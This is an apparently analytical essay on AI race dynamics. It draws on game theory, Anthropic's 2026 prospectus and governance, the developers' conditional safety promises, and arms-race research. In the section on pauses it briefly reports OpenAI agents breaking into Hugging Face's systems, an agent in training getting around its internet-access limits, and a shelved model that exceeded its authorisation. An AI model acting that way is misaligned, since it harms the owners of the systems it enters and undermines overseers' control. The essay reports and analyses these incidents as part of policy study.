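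Anthropic's prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so page counts should not be read as a measure of fear. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to look like a normal company.

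Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic as telling investors that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic too. This is a commercial version of c, so even a developer that cared only about money would have some reason to want its rivals to be careful.

Financial losses can account for only part of c, however. Nolan reports a warning in the prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a disaster cost the world $10 trillion and bankrupted a company worth $1.5 trillion, at least 85 percent of the loss would fall on other people. That part of the loss would affect the company's payoff only to the extent that the company's leaders cared about it.

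### The pressure to ship

Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned slower growth could therefore strain its finances and increase the risk of default. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

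The financial pressure over the next few months is much weaker. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), $69.8 billion of the commitments is due within 12 months, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The public offering then raised $81.3 billion, most of it for the company. Anthropic could probably afford to delay a model by a few months, but it couldn't afford to stop growing for several years. The importance of financial pressure therefore depends on how long a proposed delay would last.

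Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but this loss has little to do with this pressure. The Tech Portal attributes most of it to a non-cash charge on notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company's value rose.

OpenAI appears to be under more strain. In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as the first part of a larger round, according to the Russian marketing site Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. That $11 billion is about equal to its operating loss in one quarter. Outsiders don't know OpenAI's cash reserves, so they can't tell how long it could go without new money. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027 to see how the market receives other listings, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

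PitchBook argues that bad news in either OpenAI's or Anthropic's prospectus would immediately affect how investors value the other company. If so, a rival's misfortune can hurt a company as well as help it. For example, a slump at Anthropic might send some customers to OpenAI but make OpenAI's next share sale harder.

Anthropic also showed some impatience in the third quarter, when it paid a premium for computing power rather than do without. Rijo quotes the company as attributing its operating loss mainly to two items, one of which was $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts. Anthropic says such power costs significantly more than what it buys under long-term contracts. Paying the premium would make sense for a developer in a hurry to train its next model, but also for one with no interest in racing that had more customers than it could serve.

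### Whose payoff counts

A payoff table treats Alder as a single player, but the people in a company want different things. Anthropic describes itself on the front page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit. The passage gives no weights for these interests, so a board could claim to be balancing them whether it gave safety nine tenths of the weight or one tenth.

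A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders share control of 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Other employees get a special class of shares that can vote only on a few questions. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust.

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company, since they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trust would take over once enough founders left. If he's right, a few resignations could change Anthropic's payoffs even if its products and finances stayed the same.

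Staff also have money at stake. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders can't sell their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, although non-founder employees could sell up to a tenth of theirs on the first day. Founders can't sell for up to 365 days. In the meantime, staff wealth depends on the share price, which could make them keen on an impressive release or nervous about an accident.

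Governments can alter a developer's payoffs. In February, as Nolan recounts, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models. Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court over this. Anthropic's leaders may have refused because they care a great deal about how people use the technology, or because they expected that giving in would lose them staff and customers worth more than the government's business. Neither explanation implies much about whether Anthropic would delay a release.

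### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published conditional promises about what they will do if a rival does something or if the race reaches a certain point. Such a promise reveals part of a developer's response rule, meaning which action it will take in given circumstances, but not the payoffs that make the action attractive.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have in place as its models improve. Anthropic once promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0, released in February 2026. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the new policy calls for a pause only if Anthropic is at the front of the field and the risk of catastrophe is material. The company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead.

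This promise to delay applies when the developer has the least to lose by delaying. If Anthropic is six months ahead, it can delay for three months and still be first. A developer could make this promise whether it was terrified of disaster or only slightly worried, and the promise would distinguish between the two only if the lead were small.

Memorandum reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change by saying that if Anthropic paused while less careful developers carried on, the world would be no safer and only the leader would change. This could mean that Anthropic would gladly join a general pause, but it could also mean that Anthropic cares a great deal about who leads.

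A later statement is more relevant to whether a developer would prefer to pause if its rivals did, which is what separates the assurance game from the prisoner's dilemma. In June 2026, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help build their successors. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, the report makes a pause conditional on frontier competitors verifiably pausing too. A developer with assurance game payoffs would make that offer sincerely. A developer with prisoner's dilemma payoffs could also make it to improve its reputation, if it thought rivals would never meet the condition.

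OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, addresses the opposite case. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A rival's rush might therefore make OpenAI less strict, but because rushing in return is best in both games, the clause can't show which one OpenAI thinks it is playing.

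In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. That would be a sign of low enmity towards at least some rivals. However, OpenAI decides which rivals share its values, and a developer that trusted none of its rivals could keep such a promise without ever helping anyone.

A complete and honest list of how a developer would respond to each of a rival's moves would not show how large its payoffs are. For an assurance player, which prefers to hold back only if its rival does, the sizes of the payoffs determine how confident it must be that the rival will hold back before it does so too. Rivals are usually unsure of each other, so a shared payoff model would still have to include these sizes.

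### Pauses, a shelved release and a call to slow down

Developers reveal more about their payoffs when they give something up. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

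Neither payoff table fits these decisions well. In both games, a developer that expects its rival to rush does better by rushing too. OpenAI paused without any agreement that others would wait. Perhaps it thought they would wait anyway, since Anthropic had paused some of its own work. More likely, a developer gives up much less by pausing briefly to fix a specific problem than by choosing "hold" in the tables.

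The training pauses could come from leaders who fear a catastrophe enough to give up weeks of progress, or equally from leaders who care only about profit and expect another break-in to hurt profits more than the pause does, through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. A purely commercial developer might also shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because few businesses want to buy a model that exceeds its instructions. Shelving it may also have cost OpenAI fairly little money. The company still launched GPT-6.1 Terra in October, at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS.

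With enough information, an analyst could use OpenAI's decision to shelve the release to put a bound on its payoffs. Suppose OpenAI expected the release to bring in an extra $2 billion and raise the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. Choosing not to release would then imply that it values avoiding the accident at $200 billion or more. If it thought the release would raise the chance by five points, the bound would drop to $40 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what revenue or added risk its leaders expected.

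Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Either concern about losing control of the models or the company's coming stock market listing would explain this. If an accident had reduced a valuation of $1.5 trillion by 1 percent, shareholders would have lost $15 billion.

Amodei's essay followed in September. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down by itself.

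An assurance player would write such an essay to persuade rivals that it would hold if they did. But a developer that had just lost ground would also benefit from a general slowdown, whatever it thought about disaster, and Anthropic was then in what Mowshowitz describes as a rough quarter. Altman may have matched the pledge because he wants a slower race, or because refusing would have made OpenAI look reckless next to its main competitor. Admitting evaluators probably takes much less time than delaying a model would, so neither company gave up much.

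On the day of the listing, Amodei went further. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him promising to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary", whatever the business or political pressure. He didn't make the promise depend on what rivals do. Anthropic may face a test of it soon. Rijo quotes the company's warning that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If Anthropic then delays a valuable model while OpenAI moves ahead, that will be much stronger evidence of its payoffs than anything it did in 2026.

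### Private documents and Chinese developers

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found, has made public some of what its leaders wrote when they weren't addressing customers or investors. In an email to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI anyway, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. This suggests that he cared from the start about who won. He might have distrusted Google to handle the technology well, or he might have been appealing to Musk's known worries about Google to win his support.

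In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. He said they shared Musk's fear that the head of Google DeepMind could become a dictator through AGI. But they also feared that OpenAI's proposed structure could give Musk that kind of power, and they asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him. These founders thought a win by their own organisation could be bad if the wrong person controlled it, so a model with a single payoff for "OpenAI wins" would have left out this disagreement.

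Such emails are probably more candid than a prospectus, but they are old, and lawyers on each side chose the ones that helped their case. Sutskever has since left OpenAI, and the company's finances have changed greatly.

Far less is publicly known about most Chinese developers. Zhipu and MiniMax publish accounts because they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, discloses much less about its finances. Prices are public but hard to interpret. Yeni Safak reports that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot may have lower costs or be accepting losses to win customers. Outsiders also have little evidence of how much influence government officials have over releases, or of what senior staff write to each other about the risks. A shared payoff model that included Chinese developers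 would need to allow for several quite different types of each developer.

| Part of the payoff | Best evidence | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being first | Anthropic's revenue from new models, and its share of spending on Vercel | What a later release would have earned, and whether a lead would compound |
| Loss from being second | Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 | Other causes of the slowdown, and how much the leaders mind a rival winning |
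| Chance and cost of disaster | Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent, and the risk warnings Nolan reports | How much a delay would reduce the risk, and how leaders weigh harm to others against profit |
| Pressure to ship | Anthropic's cash and commitments, as The Tech Portal reports them | OpenAI's cash reserves, and how many of Anthropic's commitments it could cancel |
| Whose payoff counts | Voting rules in Anthropic's prospectus | How founders, trustees and staff would vote on a costly delay |
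| Response to rivals | Published conditional promises, and the pauses of August and September 2026 | Whether either developer would hold if its rival held and the delay were long |

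## How a shared model can calm a race, and when it cannot

A shared payoff model can calm a race between two developers when each would hold if the other did, but both rush because they mistakenly fear each other. With the payoffs in the assurance table, Alder holds only if it thinks Birch is at least 50% likely to hold, so the model's effect depends on whether Alder's initial estimate is above or below 50%.

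### Suspicious rivals and trusting ones

The following arithmetic uses an invented example. Two developers each independently have prisoner's dilemma payoffs with probability q and assurance payoffs otherwise. Both know q, but each knows only its own payoffs. A developer with assurance payoffs holds whenever holding is its best choice, assuming the other developer would also hold if it had assurance payoffs.

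Suppose q is 0.6. An assurance-type Alder thinks the probability that Birch will hold is at most 0.4, which is too low, so it rushes. Every other developer rushes too, so each pair produces 2 rushes. If the model reveals both types, the 16 percent of pairs with two assurance types (0.4 × 0.4) recognise each other and hold. In the other 84 percent, at least one developer rushes whatever happens, so the other rushes too. The average falls to 1.68 rushes per pair.

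Now suppose q is 0.3. An assurance-type Alder thinks there is a 0.7 probability that Birch will hold, so it holds even without the model. Only the prisoner's dilemma types rush, so there are 0.6 rushes per pair on average. With disclosure, both developers hold in 49 percent of pairs and both rush in the other 51 percent, so the average rises to 1.02.

| q | Rushes per pair without disclosure | Rushes per pair with disclosure | Chance that at least one rushes |
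|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.68 | Falls from 100 to 84 percent |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.02 | Stays at 51 percent |

Disclosure helps suspicious rivals but can hurt trusting ones. The extra rushes at q = 0.3 all come from mixed pairs, in which an assurance type would have trusted a rival that was about to rush, but rushes too once disclosure reveals this.

The harm from these extra rushes depends on how the risks combine. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, both sides bear the full harm if either rushes, so a second rush adds no danger. But if each rush has its own 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, disclosure at q = 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from 5.9 to 9.7 percent.

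The assurance types still gain from disclosure. At q = 0.3, their average payoff rises from 3.1 to 3.4 because they no longer hold back while a rival rushes. The average payoff of the prisoner's dilemma types falls from 3.4 to 2. The developers most willing to rush past a rival therefore lose the most from an accurate model and have the most reason to feed it false information.

Disclosure has the largest effect when q is near one half. It removes almost half a rush per pair when q is just above one half, and adds almost as much when q is just below. At q = 0.9 it removes only 0.02 rushes per pair, because two assurance types rarely meet.

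A real model would also make mistakes, because outsiders can infer little about developers' payoffs. Suppose q is 0.6 and the model identifies each developer's type correctly 80 percent of the time. A developer it labels an assurance type then has a 73 percent chance of being one. This is above the threshold of one half, so two assurance types with that label can still hold, and the average is 1.72 rushes per pair, almost as low as with a perfect model. An accuracy of 60 percent would be just enough for them to hold. But if holding alone gave a payoff of −10 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 12/13, and the model would have to be right about 95 percent of the time.

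### How a little hostility spreads

Political scientists have long studied this kind of fear in arms races between states. In the security dilemma, weapons that one state buys to defend itself make its neighbours feel less safe, so they buy more too. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) recount in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that Robert Jervis based his 1978 discussion of the dilemma on the stag hunt, or assurance game. He thought arms races spiral partly because the states involved don't understand the spiral.

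Kydd (1997) added uncertainty about what the other side wants. In his model, "greedy" states want war, "security seekers" want peace, and a state's early arms purchases can reveal which kind it is. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm. The example with q works the same way, since assurance types hold when q is below one half.

Baliga and Sjöström show that rarity is not always enough. In their model, hostility is a matter of degree. Two players each decide whether to arm, and each has a private cost of arming, c. If neither arms, both get 0. If both arm, each gets −c. A player that arms alone gets μ − c, where μ is the value of being ahead, and a player whose rival arms alone gets −d. Since d is larger than any possible c, every player prefers to arm if its rival does. A player with c below μ arms whatever its rival does. If a player thinks its rival will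 arm with probability p, it arms when

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

As an invented example, suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, μ is 0.1 and d is 12. One player in 100 has a cost below 0.1 and arms whatever the rival does. Because any rival might be such a player, anyone with a cost below about 0.22 also does better by arming, which raises the share who arm to 2.2 percent. That increases the risk for everyone else, so the share grows to 3.6 percent, then 5.3 percent. It reaches a quarter by the tenth step, and by the eighteenth everyone arms, even though 99 players in 100 would prefer that neither side did.

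Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of players with costs below c. When this "multiplier condition" holds, general arming is the only equilibrium, however small μ is. The condition fails if players who are almost hostile are scarce enough. For example, if F(c) is (c/10)² and μ is 1, one player in 100 is again hostile, but arming stops spreading at 1.3 percent of players.

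So two groups of developers could have equally few hostile members and behave in opposite ways. The difference also affects whether disclosure is worth the risk. In the example with q, disclosure caused more rushes when hostile types were fairly rare. Where the multiplier condition holds, everyone rushes anyway, so disclosure can't cause more rushes.

The spread also requires each side to be unsure of the other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström point out that it can't happen if one player's payoffs are common knowledge. Suppose everyone can see that Birch's cost of arming is 5. Birch fears only the one Alder in 100 that is hostile, which isn't enough to make Birch arm. Every other type of Alder can work this out, so it doesn't arm either. A model that covered only one of two rivals might therefore provide most of the calming effect. This could matter if one developer has published a prospectus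 and the other discloses almost nothing.

### When talk is enough

Developers might simply tell each other what they want. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and don't bind the sender. Every developer prefers its rival to hold back, so even a hostile one has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that an obvious scheme, in which players with low costs of arming announce themselves as hawks and the others as doves, is certain to lead to an arms race.

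In the scheme that works, players in the middle of the range, who are fairly tough but would hold if sure their rival would too, say "hawk". The most hostile players and the ordinary peaceful ones both say "dove". If both players say "hawk", each knows the other is not one of the most hostile, so both hold. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", ordinary players hold and the most hostile ones arm.

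The fairly tough players accept more arms races in return for always knowing what their rival will do. Because they separate themselves from the doves, fear no longer spreads through them from the most hostile players to the ordinary ones. As μ approaches zero, the chance that both players hold approaches one.

Applied to the invented population with evenly spread costs, these results give the following figures.

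| What the players learn | Chance that both hold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 percent |
| Each other's messages | 63 percent |
| One player's payoffs | 97 percent |
| Both players' payoffs | 98 percent |

The last three figures apply only if the players reach a peaceful equilibrium. In each of those cases, both players could still arm if each expected the other to.

Talk does worse than disclosure in this example partly because it leaves hostile players hidden. Baliga and Sjöström find that in any equilibrium where talk keeps an arms race from being certain, hostile players sometimes arm against peaceful ones who trusted them. Their example is the 1935 naval accord that limited Germany's fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, which Hitler signed without intending to respect. An accurate model of Hitler's payoffs would probably have made Britain rearm faster, and few people would now regret that.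 With AI, a developer that rushes in response to a hostile rival could cause an accident of its own, so a response that protects the developer may still leave everyone else worse off.

### What American and Soviet leaders wanted

The psychologist Scott Plous studied whether the superpowers misread each other's payoffs in this way during the Cold War. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous 1993) defines a "perceptual dilemma" as a situation in which each side most prefers mutual arms reductions and least prefers disarming while the other side arms, but thinks the other would most like to arm alone. In terms of the two payoff tables, both sides have assurance payoffs, but each believes the other has prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

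In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed the United States Senate and a group standing in for Soviet political elites, and checked the results against both governments' public declarations. He concluded that the two sides saw the payoffs differently and that neither saw them correctly. For the 1993 article, he asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what American and Soviet leaders preferred. He again favoured the perceptual dilemma as a description of the arms race by that time.

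The surveys are suggestive, but they can't establish what the leaders wanted. A senator may not admit to wanting American superiority, and a stand-in for the Soviet elite may describe Soviet aims wrongly. Australian and Israeli politicians could only report their impressions, and outsiders' impressions differed. In another survey of Australians, including federal parliamentarians and members of army and peace groups, respondents more often saw a prisoner's dilemma than a perceptual dilemma.

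Plous also thinks that American and Soviet preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. If he's right, an accurate shared model would have confirmed each side's fears during that period and eased them later. A model of AI developers might likewise need frequent updates, since outdated payoffs could falsely reassure or alarm them.

*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) tested a different remedy in an experiment. Participants played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against one of two strategies. One matched whatever the participant did, and the other cooperated unconditionally at first and then matched. Matching alone kept participants competing in both games. Starting with cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

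This fits the idea that evidence can dispel mistaken fear. However, the evidence in the experiment was a rival's cooperative behaviour, not a report about its payoffs. To cooperate in the same way, a developer would have to hold back before it knew whether its rival would rush. A shared model could spare the developer that risk, if it believed the model.

### Whether AI races have assurance payoffs

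Katzke and Futerman argue that states racing towards superintelligence are in an assurance game. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then argue that these assumptions make a race dangerous even for the winner.

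One danger is war. If China believed an American project would let the United States defeat it, China might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think this risk is small only if the rival doesn't realise what is at stake, doesn't know about the project, or expects to win the race itself. The developer might also lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat armies. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people so much power that a democracy might not survive.

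These dangers could make a joint race worse than a joint delay, as in a prisoner's dilemma. To create an assurance game, they must also make racing alone worse than a joint delay. The risk of war is a fairly good reason to think they do, because a lone project would alarm a rival. Loss of control is a weaker reason, since a state racing alone would feel less pressure and could take more care. The case is harder to make for firms, because a rival firm can't bomb a data centre and the leaders of a winning firm might not mind having more power.

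Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing is in nobody's interest. They grant that it may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and think a state can influence its opponent's choice. Their position is compatible with assurance payoffs, and it makes the decision to race depend heavily on what a state believes about its rival.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, reaches a less clear-cut conclusion. It models two states that each choose to pause or race, and the outcome depends largely on C, the harm from losing control of superintelligence relative to the value of a safe win. Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, it pauses if its rival pauses, and above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. The paper finds four possible "worlds".

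| World | What the states do | Could accurate knowledge of payoffs calm the race? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | There is no race to calm |
| Preemption | Both race | No |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Yes, if fear of the rival is the reason they race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | No, because each already does what suits it best |

In a simplified example that is not from the paper, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. Two equally capable states each win half the time if they make the same choice, and a state that races while the other pauses wins 80 percent of the time. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, the risk the paper assumes, in which case both states lose C.

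If both states pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone expects 0.68 − 0.12C, which is worse than 0.5 once C exceeds 1.5. If its rival races, a state expects 0.425 − 0.15C from racing and 0.2 − 0.12C from pausing, so it pauses only if C exceeds 7.5. The states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if C is below 1.5 and in an assurance game if C is between 1.5 and 7.5. If Birch's C is 3 but Alder believes it is 1, a shared model could correct Alder's mistaken fear that Birch would race even if it were sure Alder would pause. If Birch's C really is 1, the model would confirm that fear.

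The thresholds for C depend heavily on the assumed risk. If the risk were 5 percent instead of 15, C would have to exceed 6.5 before a state preferred a joint pause to racing alone. The paper bases its 15 percent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of very bad outcomes, so a lower figure would also be defensible. The thresholds fall when winning is worth less relative to a safe loss. If a safe loss were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the two thresholds would drop from 1.5 and 7.5 to 0.25 and 3.25.

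*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that the room for a moratorium looks limited now but is growing because more people fear losing control of AI. Its evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, such as one in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Such letters and polls are only indirect evidence of how much state or company leaders fear a disaster.

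Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks greater awareness could make restraint less likely. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his argument that governments which took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that if they fell months behind, they might never catch up. Arms control in a tight race would then be "extremely unstable". In the calculation above, the same awareness raises both C and the value of winning. Aschenbrenner may be right, but his argument doesn't show which would rise more.

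The calming mechanism also depends on developers being more inclined to rush when they expect a rival to rush. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that, in a bargaining game, players respond to expected aggression with aggression only when conflict does little harm and the first-mover advantage is large. Otherwise, each side backs down if it expects the other to be aggressive. In that case reassurance can backfire, because a developer that learns its rival is peaceful may see a chance to rush. AI seems to combine a large first-mover advantage with the possibility of a very harmful disaster, so this result doesn't clearly favour disclosure.

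### Firms that race although winning is bad for them

Some firms might race even if they knew one another's payoffs perfectly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In the model, when the market exceeds a critical size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

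Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* why a firm might race despite the risk of catastrophe. Other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would hurt the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose a firm values winning safely at 10 and a catastrophe at −20, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. Winning the race is then worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). If a rival wins, the firm gets no prize but still faces the risk of catastrophe, which is worth −8 on average. As long as somebody is going to build AGI, each firm would rather be the one to do it. The firm is not mistaken about its rivals, so a shared payoff model would not correct any false fear.

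Tan reaches a similar conclusion about the United States and China in *The Suicide Region*. Both sides share the loss from ruin, so it cancels out when each compares moving first with letting its rival do so. Each may therefore deploy early even if deployment has a negative value once the risk is included.

In the example with −2 and −8, every firm would get 0 if nobody built AGI, and each would prefer that to building it alone. If stopping altogether were possible and there were only two such firms, they would be in an assurance game, and disclosure might help. With more firms, a single one that thinks the risk is low can keep all the others racing. If each firm independently has a 10 percent chance of thinking the risk is low, the chance that none does is 81 percent with two firms, 59 percent with five, and 35 percent with ten.

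Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues focus on changing incentives rather than improving information. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to more caution leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. Bueno de Mesquita also suggests that firms may support regulation because common rules remove the pressure to sacrifice safety. A shared payoff model could help indirectly. If it showed that every firm preferred a common slowdown to the present race, a government would know that firms supported a binding rule, though it would still need to pass and enforce one.

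### Two developers that would both rather wait

Mutual rushing is an equilibrium even if Alder and Birch both have assurance payoffs and this is common knowledge, so the race may continue. Baliga and Sjöström think that rational players who knew they were in a stag hunt should be able to settle on mutual restraint, perhaps after talking, but they mention two reasons for doubt. Jervis reported that theorists of arms-race spirals expected the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to end about equally badly. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that communication is especially difficult in a stag hunt, because each player wants the other to cooperate whatever its own plans are.

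The assurance table shows what Aumann meant. Even if Alder intends to rush, it gains by persuading Birch to hold, because it gets 3 if Birch holds and 2 if Birch rushes. Alder would therefore promise to hold whether or not it meant to, and Birch knows this. The promise might still help if it led both developers to expect the same earliest release date, such as June. But Birch could believe the promise was sincere and still release in May, if it thought Alder's board might get nervous and break the promise in April.

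## When knowing the gap between rivals raises the risk

Alder and Birch could know each other's payoffs exactly and still not know which of them is ahead. The best-known warning about sharing information in an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which found that a race can become more dangerous when developers learn each other's capabilities, and even when they learn only their own. That warning is about knowing who is ahead. The teams in the paper's model know one another's payoffs from the start, so it doesn't carry over directly to a shared payoff model.

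### Capability minus safety

Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that hurts every team equally.

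µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 0.5, a team that gives up all its safety overtakes any rival that gives up none. If µ is 10, giving up all its safety gains a team only one point, while two teams differ in capability by more than three points on average.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore depends partly on how much the team fears disaster. Suppose a developer values its own safe win at 10, a rival's safe win at 6 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is (10 − 6)/(10 − 0), or 0.4. If it feared disaster more and valued it at −10, its enmity would be 4/20, or 0.2.

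Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all teams choose the same safety level. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But the half of races it would have won anyway now carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount. Neither team gains by reducing safety, so both stay fully safe.

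In the second condition, each team knows only its own capability, x. A more capable team would probably win anyway, so cutting corners on safety mostly makes the wins it already expected more dangerous. A weaker team has less to lose by cutting corners. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1.

In the third condition, everyone knows every capability. Let ∆ be the gap between the top two teams, and let s be the leader's safety level. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − ∆. It would then get almost s − ∆, compared with (1 − e)s from letting the leader win. Overtaking pays if

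s − ∆ > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > ∆/e. The leader therefore chooses ∆/e, the highest safety level at which the second team has no reason to overtake. If the gap is at least as large as e, the leader can be fully safe.

For example, with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the probability of disaster is 75%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3. The second team's expected payoff would then be just under 0.3, compared with 0.1 if it let the leader win.

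### When openness helps and when it hurts

Revealing capabilities can make a race much safer or much more dangerous, depending on the gap between the teams. Take e = 1 and µ = 2 again, and suppose the leader's capability is 1.6. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20 percent whatever the rival's capability. If both teams' capabilities are revealed and the rival's is 1.5, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. If the rival's is 0.4, the leader can be fully safe.

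The next table averages over all possible capabilities, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When µ is 10, public information is about seven times as dangerous as private information. With private information, the winner takes risks only if its own capability is low, which happens only when both teams have low capabilities. With public information, two very capable teams also take risks if their capabilities are close.

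The order reverses when e and µ are both 0.5. With private information, even the most capable possible team chooses a safety level of only one third, because a rival could be just behind it, whereas a leader that can see a wide gap under public information chooses a higher level. With five teams in the last row, it hardly matters whether capabilities are private or public.

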